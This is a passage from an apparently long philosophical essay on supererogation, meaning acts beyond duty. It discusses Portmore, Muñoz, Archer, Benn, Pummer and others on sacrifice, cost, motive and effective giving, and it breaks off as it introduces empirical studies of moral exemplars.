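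The rule also deals with the collapsing building. Suppose a second clinic would use the helper's three months' pay to treat only half as many children, and she would be equally happy to give to either. The gift to the second clinic scores 4 morally and 0 for the helper herself. The better gift is higher on both rankings, so giving to the second clinic is wrong, while keeping the money is still allowed. A person who chooses her charity because of a moving talk could therefore act wrongly by giving away three months' pay, even though she was allowed to give nothing.

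So a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one, since the wasteful gift scores 4 and keeping the money scores 0. Muñoz accepts this, and thinks we should expect it once rightness depends on two things instead of one. Tucker rejects it in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, arguing that permissible acts are always better than impermissible ones, because otherwise morality would recommend acts that it also forbids. According to Muñoz, Horton's own solution is that you must save somebody if you are willing to lose your arms. If Horton is right, the elation that made the helper willing to give may also have made it wrong for her to keep the money.

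Portmore also has to address the overall ranking, on which keeping the money ranks higher, 10 to 8. The generous woman has then acted against the balance of her reasons, as if she had made a mistake. It is strange to say this about someone who has given a stranger a kidney. In what Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz call the *shadow paradox*, a reason strong enough to stop the gift from being a duty may also stop it from being the better choice.

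One response is that the reasons on each side are equally strong, but then the gift would become a duty as soon as it cost her a penny less. Derek Parfit held that such reasons are only imprecisely comparable. A person may find neither of two careers better than the other, and a slightly higher salary for one may not settle the choice. Likewise, a small change in the cost of the gift would not make it a duty. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz reply that if the gift and the money are comparable only in this way, giving is still no more choiceworthy than keeping the money. Portmore's defenders can accept this, since they say only that the gift is *morally* better. But most people who admire a kidney donor think her reasons for donating were good enough to justify her choice, and some think they were the best reasons she had.

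Portmore's rule also implies that some sacrifices are wrong even though they make nobody else worse off. He acknowledges that this sounds implausible but defends it. It sounds more plausible in an extreme case, such as a man giving up a leg to spare a stranger a bruise. If the man's own welfare counts at all in the moral ranking, he should not make that sacrifice.

### Olivia and the baseball game

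Small favours raise a different problem. They involve so little sacrifice that the moral reason for doing them would usually come first on both rankings, which would make them duties. Horgan and Timmons (2010) think such favours are optional for a simpler reason.

In their example, Olivia meets Mary, a neighbour whose husband has died of cancer. Mary loves baseball but has stopped going to games because she has nobody to go with. Olivia has no particular interest in baseball, but the next day she thinks it would be nice to offer to go with Mary, and asks herself why not. Mary is delighted, and they go to a game.

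Horgan and Timmons consider how Olivia experiences this decision. She sees a reason to invite Mary but feels no demand to do so, as someone facing a duty would. They argue that we should take such experiences at face value unless we have grounds to distrust them, and conclude that some moral reasons only *confer merit*. Such a reason makes an act good without even tending to make it a duty, so the act can be optional even when no opposing reason outweighs it.

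Suppose Olivia had not called Mary, and her husband asked her why. Horgan and Timmons think she could say she just didn't feel like it. This would explain her decision without excusing it, because she would need no excuse. Someone who helps only when she feels like it could always give the same answer. Olivia's case suggests that this answer is sometimes perfectly good, but it is a terrible one when the helper is asked why she left a man lying in the street.

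The philosopher James Dreier has suggested that only reasons of justice can require us to act, and that reasons to help other people never do. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz reject this because it would make easy rescues optional. We could let Singer's drowning child die to keep our clothes clean, or let a hundred children die when we could save them without any sacrifice. They think great sacrifices are optional because of how much the helper gives up, not because helping is optional by nature. They also wonder whether Olivia's reason would require her to invite Mary if she were not entitled to spend her evenings as she liked.

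Horgan and Timmons are in a better position than Dreier because they do not extend their account to dangerous rescues. They can explain why Olivia may stay at home, but they therefore have no explanation of why Urmson's soldier may take cover, even though the reason to save his comrades is one of the strongest there is.

### Muñoz's prerogatives

Muñoz agrees with Portmore that something has to count against the demand to help, but he thinks it is a *prerogative* rather than a reason. On his view, a prerogative permits a person to act in a certain way without giving her any reason to do so. For example, you may refuse to donate a kidney because it is yours, but the fact that it is yours gives you no reason to refuse.

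He gives each option in the collapsing building two numbers, one for the reasons in its favour and one for the prerogative. The reasons come to 1 for doing nothing, 5 for saving one person and 10 for saving both. Only doing nothing has a prerogative, which is 10 because it keeps your arms intact. An option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh its own reasons and prerogative combined.

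Doing nothing totals 11, more than the 10 in favour of saving both, so it is not wrong. Saving one person totals only 5, so it is wrong. These verdicts match most people's judgements, as do those of Portmore's rule. But the reasons alone favour saving both by 10 to 1, so a person who gives up her arms for two strangers does what she has most reason to do. Muñoz thus avoids the shadow paradox.

Muñoz's solution requires us to believe in prerogatives, which are permissions that do not come from reasons. Many philosophers consider them an unnecessary addition. Muñoz traces them to duties that people owe to themselves and can waive, much as a lender can release a borrower from a debt. A woman who donates a kidney waives a duty to herself to protect her own body. If she keeps the kidney, she has not waived that duty, and nobody else can waive it for her.

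This gives the helper some protection in case D, since months of evenings are a large part of her life, but it does not settle whether the protection is strong enough. Muñoz and Portmore both show that an act can be best and yet optional without contradiction, but the numbers in their accounts are as hard to determine as Scheffler's M.

### Philosophers who deny that anything goes beyond duty

The paradox also disappears if the gift was not optional. In her 1982 reply to Urmson, also titled *'Saints and Heroes'*, Elizabeth Pybus argues that if our praise for the soldier is moral, it commits us to thinking that people ought to be like him. She thinks it is confused to call self-sacrifice the highest moral ideal but see no need to pursue it.

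Pybus thinks we praise heroic acts for the courage behind them, which everybody can have. She holds that we must all be as brave as we humanly can be, and that this requires different things of different people. A person with agoraphobia who goes out to do an elderly neighbour's shopping may be as brave as a soldier who falls on a grenade. Pybus does not conclude that all soldiers should throw themselves on grenades, which would be pointless, or that every doctor should leave for a plague-ridden city, since the rest of the world needs doctors too.

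She also answers Urmson's argument about demands by pointing out that most of us think honesty is a duty, even though we don't go around demanding it. This reply is not quite enough, because Urmson asks whether a demand would be legitimate, not whether people make one. We would be entitled to demand honesty of a man who was lying to us.

Her central argument is also too quick. If I admire the soldier, I may have to agree that people ought to be brave, but not that they ought to be as brave as he was. I can think that everybody should have a certain amount of courage and that he had far more than that. Pybus would say that my admiration for the extra courage was not moral admiration, but Urmson disputes this.

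Still, Pybus's point about temperament applies to someone who helps only when they feel like it. We would scoff at a man who said he need not be fair because he was inclined to play favourites. She thinks selfishness is no better an excuse, and the same would go for never feeling like helping drunks.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hale holds that no good act is optional, and that a person may omit one only if it conflicts with another duty that matters at least as much. On her view, nobody has a duty to take a pleasant holiday, so anyone who could spend the money on relieving suffering in Africa must do that instead. She argues that people who fail to do such good acts feel that they need an excuse. Horgan and Timmons reply that Olivia would need no excuse for not taking Mary to the baseball game. Hale may be right about the holiday and wrong about the game,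 since the people who would benefit from the money need it much more than Mary needs company.

*Must we be perfect?* (Fritts and Miller, 2020) gives the fullest recent argument that the best possible act is always obligatory, and so never optional. Fritts and Miller allow that a person who gives to a fairly effective charity instead of the best one does some good, but they hold that she falls short of her duty. They call such acts "subobligatory", a category that would include many of the gifts most of us admire.

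Fritts and Miller point out that none of the main moral theories leads us to expect supererogation, or acts beyond duty. Utilitarians require us to produce the best result. Rule utilitarians require us to follow the rules that would generally produce the best results, which might mean giving 20 per cent of our income. If giving more would make donors resentful, it would not be better, and if it wouldn't make them resentful, it is hard to see why they should stop at 20. Virtue ethicists tell us to hit the target that a virtuous person would hit, but then have to explain why anything less than the best act would hit it. Fritts and Miller say philosophers believe in supererogation mostly because of their intuitions about particular cases.

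They then try to undermine these intuitions. People reliably overestimate their own abilities, and probably their own goodness. They also tend to behave worse after doing something good, or even imagining it. So we should expect people to underestimate their duties. And if duty doesn't always require the morally best act, nobody seems able to say how much it does require, or how we could have learned this.

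The point about our vanity is fair, but it doesn't settle what duty requires. Someone can also flatter herself under a lenient standard by thinking she has met it when she hasn't, as the helper in case B seems to do. Self-interest also can't explain all the intuitions. A man who needs a kidney has a strong motive to think that strangers owe him one, yet many people in his position don't think so. We can't say exactly where duty ends, but we also can't say exactly how much pain justifies breaking a promise, and we don't conclude from this that promises bind us absolutely.

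Fritts and Miller allow that ignorance, inability or the extreme difficulty of an act can free people from blame. The soldier who takes cover may therefore have done wrong without deserving blame. This makes their conclusion less harsh, but a person with an excuse has still done something she should regret, and perhaps apologise for. It would be strange for a healthy woman who has not donated a kidney to apologise to each patient on the waiting list.

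Dale Dorsey tries to reconcile the two sides. As Archer explains, Dorsey accepts that morality requires the best act, but he distinguishes this from what a person ought to do all things considered, including her own good. The soldier would then have a moral duty to fall on the grenade, but it would be reasonable for him not to. Dorsey calls an act supererogatory if it is morally better than this wider standard requires. Archer objects that this abandons the reason for believing in such acts, which was that nobody could demand the soldier's death or blame him for staying alive. Dorsey's wider requirement is also not what people mean by "duty". We tell a friend that she must take her medicine, but we do not normally mean that she has a moral duty to do so.

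### Latitude in the duty to help

Some followers of Kant look for a middle way in his distinction between two kinds of duty. A *perfect duty*, such as the duty not to make lying promises, tells us what to do or avoid on each occasion. An *imperfect duty* requires us to adopt an aim, such as the happiness of other people, but leaves us latitude in when, how and how much we act on it. The helper's gift might then be one way of fulfilling the duty to help others, which required her to do something for them at some time but not to give this particular gift.

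Fritts and Miller discuss the best-known version of this idea, by Thomas Hill. On his account, an act can go beyond duty if it serves an imperfect duty, no stricter duty applies, and the person had an acceptable alternative. She must also have acted on the same principle often and continually, and she must act from a sense of duty. The feeling-dependent helper fails these last two conditions, so Hill would not count even her gift of three months' pay as going beyond duty.

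Hill includes the sense of duty because Kant thought that nothing else gives an act moral worth. Marcia Baron objects that Hill thereby makes a duty of what was supposed to go beyond duty. The problem also arises apart from motives, because Kant sometimes describes an imperfect duty as a duty to have a certain aim. On that description, a person who performs many acts of charity only has the aim she ought to have, so she does not exceed her duty. Portmore has more recently suggested that people can exceed the duty by having a better attitude than it requires, for example more compassion than a just person needs.

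Latitude alone also doesn't explain why some permitted options are better than others. Fritts and Miller give the example of the duty to feed one's child. Parents have latitude because they must do this regularly but not at any particular minute, yet a parent who hands over an extra apple has not gone beyond the call of duty. A satisfactory account has to explain how the woman who gives the clinic an extra month's pay differs from that parent. The obvious answer is that the children at the clinic still need the money, but then we still have to explain why she may ignore their need.

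Latitude does, however, help explain the case of the drunk man. A parent may choose when to feed a child, but must feed a child who has eaten nothing for two days. Similarly, someone with a general duty to help may choose whom to help and when, until she meets a man who will die unless she helps him now.

### Caution against selfishness

Seyyed Mohsen Eslami and Alfred Archer draw on Miskawayh, an eleventh-century Persian philosopher, to try to supply what the Kantian account lacks. They accept that there is often no exact amount a person should help, only a range of permissible amounts. But people naturally favour themselves, so anyone who stays near the stingy end of the range risks slipping below it. A person who gives more than she has to keeps a safe distance from stinginess, much as a careful driver stays well under the speed limit. This makes her act morally better, but it is still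 optional because less generous acts were also within the range.

Eslami and Archer (2025) claim in *The Cautionary Account of Supererogation* that their account has two advantages over the view that acts beyond duty are optional because they involve sacrifice. It allows a kind act to go beyond duty even if it also benefits the person who does it, and it can explain why some sacrifices are neither permissible nor praiseworthy. Alireza Kazemi replied that many cautious acts, such as choosing a safe investment, have nothing to do with supererogation, so something other than caution must separate those that do. He added that someone can go beyond duty without any caution, fully confident that she is doing so.

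*A Defense of the Cautionary Approach to Supererogation* (Archer and Eslami, 2026) gives three conditions for an act to be supererogatory. Several acts must be permissible, people must have a natural tendency to some relevant kind of wrong, and the act must lie further from this wrong than some of the other permissible acts do. For example, a passer-by at a burning building may call the fire brigade or run in to save a stranger. Running in is supererogatory because it lies further from selfishness. The safe investor does not meet the conditions. How sure the rescuer feels does not matter, because "caution" here describes how the act relates to a common vice, not her state of mind.

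These replies deal with Kazemi's objections but leave a bigger difficulty, which Archer and Eslami partly concede. They admit that their account is revisionary, since it makes a heroic act better because it is part of a generous way of fulfilling a general duty to promote other people's happiness. Most of us would say the rescue was better because it gave the stranger a better chance of living, and guarding against selfishness seems a minor benefit by comparison.

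The feeling-dependent helper shows the difficulty. Her gift meets all three conditions, because she could have given much less, people tend to be selfish, and giving three months' pay is far from selfish. But a margin of safety is valuable because it makes a person more likely to do her duty consistently, and her gift doesn't have this effect. She gives when a talk elates her and walks past the next person who disgusts her. If the gift still went beyond duty, as most people would say, it must have been better because of the good it did for the children.

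### What a person should do but does not have to do

Most parties to this dispute assume that once a person has done her duty, morality can rank her remaining options, but there is nothing more she morally *should* do. Elizabeth Harman rejects this in *Heroes and Jerks* (2026), arguing that sometimes a person *should* do something, for moral reasons, although she does not *have to*. Sometimes she should be a hero, and sometimes she should not be a jerk even though she is permitted to be one.

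People also distinguish recommendations from requirements outside morality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, telling someone she ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition is a recommendation, while telling her she ought to attend the next faculty meeting may be binding. Harman's claim goes further than saying that some permissible acts are better than others, since a person can agree that an act is better and still deny that she should do it. Tucker would narrow this gap, because he holds that if one act is better than another, morality recommends it. He adds that such recommendations are especially useful when both acts are permissible.

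If Harman is right, Pybus was partly right too. Admiring the soldier may commit us to thinking that people should sometimes do what he did, but not to thinking that they must. Olivia's excuse also looks weaker. She did not have to invite Mary, but if she had stayed at home because she didn't feel like going out, a friend could have told her that she should have called, without accusing her of doing wrong.

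The same kind of criticism applies to case D, where arguments about duty were inconclusive. Even if the helper did not have to nurse her colleague every evening, perhaps she should have visited him on Sundays. His bad temper would be a poor reason not to go. By helping only when it feels good, she ignores every "should" that does not please her. She can do this for years without breaking a duty, provided she never meets anyone in the drunk man's position.

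## Whether going beyond duty must cost the giver

Under Portmore's rule, the woman in case C was free to keep her three months' pay, because giving it away scored higher than keeping it morally (8 to 0) but lower overall (8 to 10). These scores leave out her elation by counting the gift as worth 0 to her. If feeling elated is good for her, that 0 is too low, and a small increase is enough to change the result.

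Suppose the pleasure of giving is worth 3. Giving then scores 11 overall against 10 for keeping the money, so it is better both morally and overall. She therefore has to give, even though giving leaves her 7 units worse off. Guilt has a similar effect. If she would take no pleasure in giving but would feel bad about keeping the money, the score for keeping it might fall from 10 to 7, below the 8 for giving.

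| The giver | Overall score for keeping | Overall score for giving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing either way | 10 | 8 | Optional |
| Would enjoy giving | 10 | 11 | Required |
| Would feel guilty about keeping the money | 7 | 8 | Required |

All three women earn the same and could help the same children, but only the one who doesn't care is allowed to keep her money. If that is right, people who love helping seldom go beyond duty, because their love of helping makes their good deeds duties.

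### Worse off overall, or worse off in some respect

Many philosophers think that every supererogatory act involves a sacrifice, and that this sacrifice stops it from being a duty. Heroic examples fit this view. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* (Archer 2016) begins with Adel Termos, who had just witnessed a bombing outside a mosque in Beirut when he saw a second suicide bomber heading for a crowd. Termos tackled the man and died in the explosion, but saved the crowd. Archer agrees that this was a sacrifice, but denies that every act beyond duty must involve one.

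He distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the *Self-Sacrifice View*, a supererogatory act leaves the doer worse off overall than something else she could have done would have. On the *Weak Sacrifice View*, it need only leave her worse off in some respect, even if she gains on balance. The footballer Lionel Messi left Argentina and his family as a boy to join Barcelona's youth team, and he says that he made sacrifices. It makes sense to call them sacrifices even if the move was good for him on the whole, because a career does not replace the years he missed with his family.

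The gift in case C meets both conditions despite the giver's elation. Smaller gifts are harder to classify. In Michael Ferry's example, you buy a friend a book on sale. She is delighted, and you enjoy surprising her. Ferry thinks this goes beyond duty without any significant sacrifice. Archer replies that we can't yet tell whether you made one, because although you may be happier than you were before you bought the book, you might have been happier still if you had spent the money on yourself. Even if nothing else would have pleased you more, you have still spent money, and that is enough of a cost to satisfy the Weak Sacrifice View.

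Archer therefore changes the example so that the gift is free. You are buying a book for yourself, the shop offers a second copy at no charge, and you take it for your friend. Carrying it home still takes some effort, but an e-book would avoid that. The example is then too trivial to prove much. Some people would say that you ought to pass on a gift that requires no sacrifice, and most have no firm opinion about whether you have a duty to give a friend a free e-book. Portmore, and Horgan and Timmons, also allow that trivial favours can go beyond duty without sacrifice, but hold that more important acts cannot. To refute them, Archer needs an enjoyable act that does serious good.

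### The Free Help Guy and No Help Nigel

Archer found an example in a newspaper. An anonymous Londoner known as the Free Help Guy offered strangers free help over the internet. He helped one man look for his estranged father and several people find jobs. He declined to call this altruism, because "I've got more out of this than anyone else". If he is right about himself, and would otherwise have spent the afternoon watching dull television, then helping would not leave him worse off in any respect. Archer invents a counterpart, No Help Nigel, who finds helping people even more boring than the television.

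Archer thinks that both sacrifice views rest on what he calls the *No Cost Principle*, that it is wrong to do the morally worse of two acts if the better one would cost you no more. Dorsey, for example, suggests that giving half your salary to Oxfam goes beyond duty if you would really miss the money, and is a duty if you would hardly notice. But the principle also makes it the Free Help Guy's duty to spend his free afternoons on strangers, while Nigel may stay on the sofa because other people's troubles bore him. Archer objects that boredom isn't the kind of thing that can release anyone from a duty. He adds that, under this principle, a saint who was happiest when doing good could never go beyond duty, although we usually think that saints do so more than anyone else.

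Archer argues that a duty to do what you enjoy can still be a burden, because people often fail to do what is good for them. If the Free Help Guy has such a duty, he does wrong when he gives in to laziness one afternoon, while Nigel does nothing wrong by doing the same. Having only one permissible way to spend an afternoon can also be a burden, even if that way is pleasant.

Another way to defend the sacrifice views is to accept that good people owe more. Andrew Flescher, in a book on heroes and saints, argues that heroes do not exceed their duty, because their sense of duty has expanded. Archer replies that people who take more pleasure in doing good are not always more committed to it. Wolf's Rational Saint does good by strength of will and gets no pleasure from it, while a warm-hearted, weak-willed woman might feel happy whenever she does right but often fail to do it. If commitment increases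 a person's duties, the saint should owe more. But if pleasure increases them by reducing the sacrifice, the weak-willed woman owes more, which is hard to believe.

A defender of the sacrifice views could still compare the Free Help Guy to a rich woman. Most people think that she owes more than a poor woman, partly because she will miss a given sum less. If the Free Help Guy misses nothing by helping, perhaps he owes more too. The comparison has some force, but the poor woman's excuse doesn't reflect badly on her character, while Nigel's excuse is that he doesn't care much about other people. If people owed less the less they cared about others, they would be excused by the same indifference we criticise in them.

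Nigel may have other excuses that do count. If he dreads visiting hospitals because his wife died in one, a visit requires a sacrifice from him that it does not require from the Free Help Guy, and his dread is not a moral failing. So the objection to the sacrifice views applies only to feelings that consist in caring, or not caring, about the people who need help. Other feelings may still affect what a person must do.

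### Room for one's own projects

Archer argues that duty has limits for a different reason, which is that people need room to choose and pursue their own projects, and morality cannot require so much that they have none. The Free Help Guy would have been permitted to spend his afternoons writing a novel or collecting stamps, whether or not he would have enjoyed these more. Archer draws on the philosopher Violetta Igneski, who argues that we should help people in need to shape their own lives, as well as to survive. If such lives are worth securing for them, we must be permitted to have them too.

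On this account, the woman in case C was free to keep her money, however much the talk had elated her, because her need to run her own life doesn't depend on her mood that evening. Nursing the dying colleague in case D would greatly reduce her control over her life, while waiting ten minutes for an ambulance in case B would hardly reduce it.

The account does less well with the cases Archer began with. A duty to pass on a free book would leave you as much room for your projects as before, so it is unclear why the gift should be optional. Archer could answer that a duty to do every favour that requires no sacrifice would add up, since there is always another one to do. He also doesn't say how much room people need, just as Scheffler doesn't say what the number M is.

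### What counts as a cost

Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, thinks that going beyond duty involves a cost, but that philosophers have misunderstood how the cost matters. She does not assume that cost decides what our duties are, and she allows that duty might sometimes require enormous sacrifices. Once we know which acts are permissible, we can ask which of them costs the doer least, which Benn calls the *bare minimum*. An act is optional, in the sense that matters for going beyond duty, if it is permissible and costs the doer, or risks costing her, more than the bare minimum.

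Suppose a man has to give a friend bad news, and he may do so by email or in person. Either way he does his duty, so the visit is not something separate from it. But the visit is harder for him and better for his friend, so by going he both does his duty and exceeds it. Benn also imagines finding £20 with no obvious owner. If you give £10 of it to charity, you are still £10 richer than you were, but the gift cost you £10 because you could have kept it all. Risks count as costs too. Otherwise, as the philosopher M. W. Jackson put it, "there could only be dead heroes", yet a rescuer who jumps on to a railway track and climbs out unhurt is still a hero.

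Benn's measure is stricter than Archer's for gifts that cost nothing. Horgan and Timmons imagine that Olivia already has a spare ticket when she invites Mary to the baseball game, and they think the invitation still goes beyond duty. In Benn's starker version, Olivia finds a ticket in the street for a game she can't attend, with a bin on her right and Mary on her left. Handing the ticket to Mary may show that Olivia is kind, but Benn denies that it goes beyond duty, because it costs Olivia no more than throwing the ticket away. Benn suspects that throwing it away would be bad but permitted.

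This seems to bring back Archer's problem, because someone who loves helping at a soup kitchen loses nothing by going. Benn compares her with a fan who misses a Beyoncé concert to help a stranger. Missing the concert is a cost to the fan but not to someone who hates the music, and nobody objects to that difference. However, Benn proposes leaving out of the calculation any pleasure a person gets from the features that make her act morally good. The cost of an evening at the soup kitchen would then be what it would cost someone with the same ordinary tastes and only enough concern for others to do her duty.

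A volunteer who would be happier at the soup kitchen than at home because she is helping people still bears a cost by going. But if she enjoys it only because her friends work there, that pleasure counts, and the evening may cost her nothing. The same distinction applies to the feeling-dependent helper. In case A, she enjoys chatting with a cheerful neighbour, so carrying his shopping may cost her very little. In case C, if she is elated because sick children will be treated, we leave the elation out. Her own score for giving then goes back from 3 to 0, and the gift is optional again.

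In support, Benn notes that when somebody jumps on to a railway track, we say he risked his life without wondering whether he was happier for having done it. This shows how people usually talk about cost, but not why they should talk that way. Archer's comparison of Nigel and the Free Help Guy gives a reason, since it would be unfair to give people more duties because they care more. Heyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also thinks a supererogatory act involves some cost, if only a marginal one, even when the person enjoys doing it.

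On both Benn's and Archer's accounts, then, an enjoyable gift can go beyond duty. Benn and Archer disagree about free tickets, but the woman who gives three months' pay has done more than she had to, and she would have been just as free to keep the money if the talk had bored her.

### Giving for the sake of the feeling

Suppose now that she gave to feel elated, and cared about the children's treatment only because it would elate her. Some philosophers would say such a gift cannot go beyond duty, however much she gave up.

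Heyd's condition that the doer must intend to benefit someone might seem to exclude her gift. *Supererogation and The Intentions of The Agent* (Archer, 2013) explains why some such condition is needed. Julie and Jane each send a large sum to charity and save hundreds of people from starvation. But Jane sent hers by mistake while trying to move money between two of her own accounts, and she would like it back. Only Julie went beyond duty, although their money did the same good.

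An intention in this sense is what a person means to bring about, while her motive is what makes her want to. Sheldon Peterfreund thought that going beyond duty also requires a good motive. He imagined two doctors who go to help in a plague-ridden city, one out of concern for the sick and the other for the adventure, and held that only the first goes beyond duty. Archer disagrees. A woman who pays her taxes out of fear of punishment has still done her duty, so it would be odd if a poor motive could stop an act from going beyond duty.

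Archer also appeals to how people talk. In 2007 Wesley Autrey jumped onto the tracks of the New York subway and held a fallen stranger down while a train came to a stop above them. The mayor said Autrey had gone beyond the call of duty, and mentioned his intention but not his motive. Archer thinks the description would have been just as accurate if Autrey had wanted glory or a place in heaven.

Heyd's condition is therefore easier to meet than it sounds. The woman who wanted to feel elated intended the children to be treated, because that was how she expected to get the feeling. Her gift would fail the condition only if she had not had the children in mind at all, for example if she had bought a concert ticket without noticing that the proceeds went to the clinic.

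Archer would relax the condition further, because some people go beyond duty without aiming to benefit anyone. In an example he takes from Gregory Mellema, terrorists threaten to torture a prisoner unless he renounces his government, and the prisoner refuses on principle, knowing that nobody will ever hear of it. Archer's other example is Simon Wiesenthal, who survived the Holocaust and spent his life tracking down fugitive Nazis. Even if he wanted only justice, and not to make anyone better off, his work seems to go beyond duty. Archer therefore requires only that the person intend the feature of the act that gives it merit, such as standing by one's principles or saving a life. She need not think of that feature as moral, so a nihilist who runs into a burning building out of sympathy for the people inside meets the condition.

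Whether the person deserves praise is a separate question. Archer (2016), in *Are Acts of Supererogation Always Praiseworthy?*, imagines a power-hungry candidate for mayor who rescues a child from a fire purely to win votes. The rescue is optional and better than phoning the fire brigade, but she deserves no moral praise for it. Many philosophers make praiseworthiness part of the definition of supererogation, and Jason Kawall defends this by arguing that a term for acts in which "everything goes right" is useful. Archer objects that philosophers cannot define the word as they please, because Christian theologians used it long before them.

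By Archer's standard, the donor who gives for the elation goes beyond duty but earns little or no credit, while by Kawall's she does not go beyond duty. Archer and Kawall agree about what happened to the children and how much she deserves to be admired. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what "going beyond duty" means.

Benn (2018), in *Intentions, Motives and Supererogation*, finds a more serious difficulty. Amy, Beth and Clara each save a man from drowning at some risk to themselves. Amy is moved by his plight, Beth wants her name in the paper, and Clara wants to torture him later. John Stuart Mill, whose distinction between intention and motive Heyd adopts, thought that Clara's act was not good because her intention was different. But it is hard to see why Clara's further purpose should be part of her intention if Beth's is only a motive. If further purposes count, it is doubtful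 that Beth's rescue, or a gift made for the sake of elation, goes beyond duty. If they don't, Clara's rescue goes beyond duty.

One way to separate these cases is to ask how the further purpose affects the person in need. Clara saves a man as a step towards doing something terrible to him. The donor wants to feel elated, but the children she helps get the same treatment as they would from a giver with better motives. Her wish could still harm other children if it leads her to choose a clinic that does less good.

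### Two arms and two children

Derek Parfit described the underlying problem in 1982. By making a great sacrifice, you can save one of a stranger's arms, or by making the same sacrifice, you can save both. Most people think you may do nothing, but that if you help, it would be wrong to save only one arm. Horton's example of the two people you can rescue by losing the use of your own arms has the same structure.

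Horton saw that these two judgements seem to lead to a third. Suppose the people in danger are children, and a man dislikes one of them and is willing to lose his arms only to save the other. If saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems that he ought to save neither. But it is absurd to discourage him from saving a child's life.

Horton answers that this man must save both, since he is willing to lose his arms. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points out that everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it. Horton's solution therefore implies that nobody who has made a sacrifice for others was free not to make it, so no such sacrifice was supererogatory. Pummer also imagines two men who both keep their arms. One was willing either to give them up or to keep them, and the other was never willing to give them up. On Horton's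 solution only the first man has done wrong, and Pummer remarks that "presumably morality does not ask less of scrooges". Archer's objection about Nigel is much the same. The doctor's talk made the woman in case C willing to give, and it would be strange if that had taken away her right to change her mind.

Pummer rejects the step from the two judgements to the third. He distinguishes what a person ought to do from what she ought to do if she is not going to do something else. For example, someone who is going to commit murder regardless ought at least to do it gently, but that does not make gentle murder permissible. Similarly, it is wrong to save only one child, but if the man is not going to save both, he may save one or neither.

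A more extreme case makes this easier to accept. One button will save a hundred children, and another will save the same hundred and also prevent one more child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of burning coals, where you will die in agony. You may refuse to press either. If you are going to die for the hundred, it is wrong to let the other child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone about to press the first button that she should press neither instead.

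### The moving charity and the effective one

Pummer and Horton both think this reasoning applies to charitable giving, where people usually assume that because they don't have to give, they may give wherever they like. Suppose the woman in case C could give three months' pay either to the doctor whose talk elated her, who can treat twenty children with it, or to another clinic, which she knows only from a dull annual report and which can treat forty. She may keep her pay, but if she gives it away, Pummer would say it is wrong to give it to the doctor, because she could do much more good at no greater cost.

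In Horton's example, the man who saves both children saves the child he would have saved anyway, but here the twenty children at the doctor's clinic go untreated if she sends the money elsewhere. Pummer considers a version in which you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or five others. He admits that saving the one is less obviously wrong here, but argues that if it is wrong to save one rather than five when neither rescue requires a sacrifice, it is also wrong when both require the same sacrifice.

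Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, replies that the rescue cases support a much narrower duty. In his view, it covers only help that people have a claim to, not every kind of good a donor might do. Even among people with claims, it may not always require her to help the greater number. The sick children at both clinics plausibly have claims to help, so his reply would not justify ignoring the difference between the clinics. But it would make it harder to argue that someone who gives to a museum does wrong by not choosing a more effective museum.

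In *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018), the philosopher Jeff McMahan recalls being asked about Leona Helmsley, who had left her money to dogs rather than to people. He answered that giving even two million dollars to a single little dog was like "setting the money on fire in front of a group of poor people". He later thought this answer naive. According to Pummer, McMahan suggests that when a rescuer could save two children, saving only one is wrong, because the rescuer ought to save both, but not impermissible, because it is better than doing nothing, which is permissible. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be wrong but not impermissible, and thinks his own conditional permission expresses the point better.

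The woman might object that the two gifts don't really cost the same, because only one would make her happy. Portmore's rule partly supports this objection. Suppose the doctor's clinic scores 4 morally because it treats half as many children, and the woman's pleasure in giving to it is worth 5.

| Option | Moral score | Score for herself | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 10 | 10 |
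| Give to the more effective clinic | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Give to the doctor's clinic | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The more effective clinic is better morally, but the doctor's clinic is better overall. Neither beats the other on both rankings, so the giver may choose either. If her pleasure were worth only 3, the doctor's clinic would score 7 overall, and giving to it would be wrong. So if we count her pleasure, a strong enough feeling makes it permissible to fund treatment for twenty children instead of forty.

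Benn's way of measuring cost removes this excuse. If we leave out the pleasure she takes in helping, the two gifts cost her the same, and the doctor's clinic loses 4 to 8 on both rankings. Leaving out that pleasure also kept the gift from becoming a duty when she enjoyed it. She cannot consistently ignore her elation to deny that she must give and then appeal to it to justify choosing the doctor.

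She could give better reasons. Archer defends leaving people room for their own projects, which might cover a woman who has raised money for the doctor's clinic for years, or whose son was a patient there, because supporting that clinic is part of the life she has chosen. It would hardly cover someone who first heard about the clinic that evening. She could also say that the money is hers to spend as she likes, however small or large a sacrifice giving it would be. Pummer grants that such permissions may exist, but he doubts that they are strong enough to justify using what is yours to save one person when you could save many more.

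Even if she is wrong to prefer the doctor's clinic, it doesn't follow that she should keep her money. Muñoz holds that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one, and treating twenty children is better than treating none. Pummer's view doesn't depend on that claim, but it leads to similar advice. A friend should tell her about the other clinic before she pays. If she has read the report and still won't give to anyone except the doctor, the friend should not talk her out of giving.

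## What heroes, rescuers and donors say moved them

The woman in case C gave because a talk had elated her. Several researchers have asked real people who gave up far more than three months' pay what moved them. Some mention the satisfaction they felt afterwards, but most of the answers the researchers quote are about somebody's need or having had no choice.

In *Some Do Care* (1992), the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon studied 23 people widely admired for their moral conduct. They included Suzie Valdez, who fed the poor of Ciudad Juárez, and the civil rights activist Virginia Durr. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had risked their lives to help others escape the Holocaust, and the political scientist Kristen Renwick Monroe later interviewed Holocaust rescuers at length.

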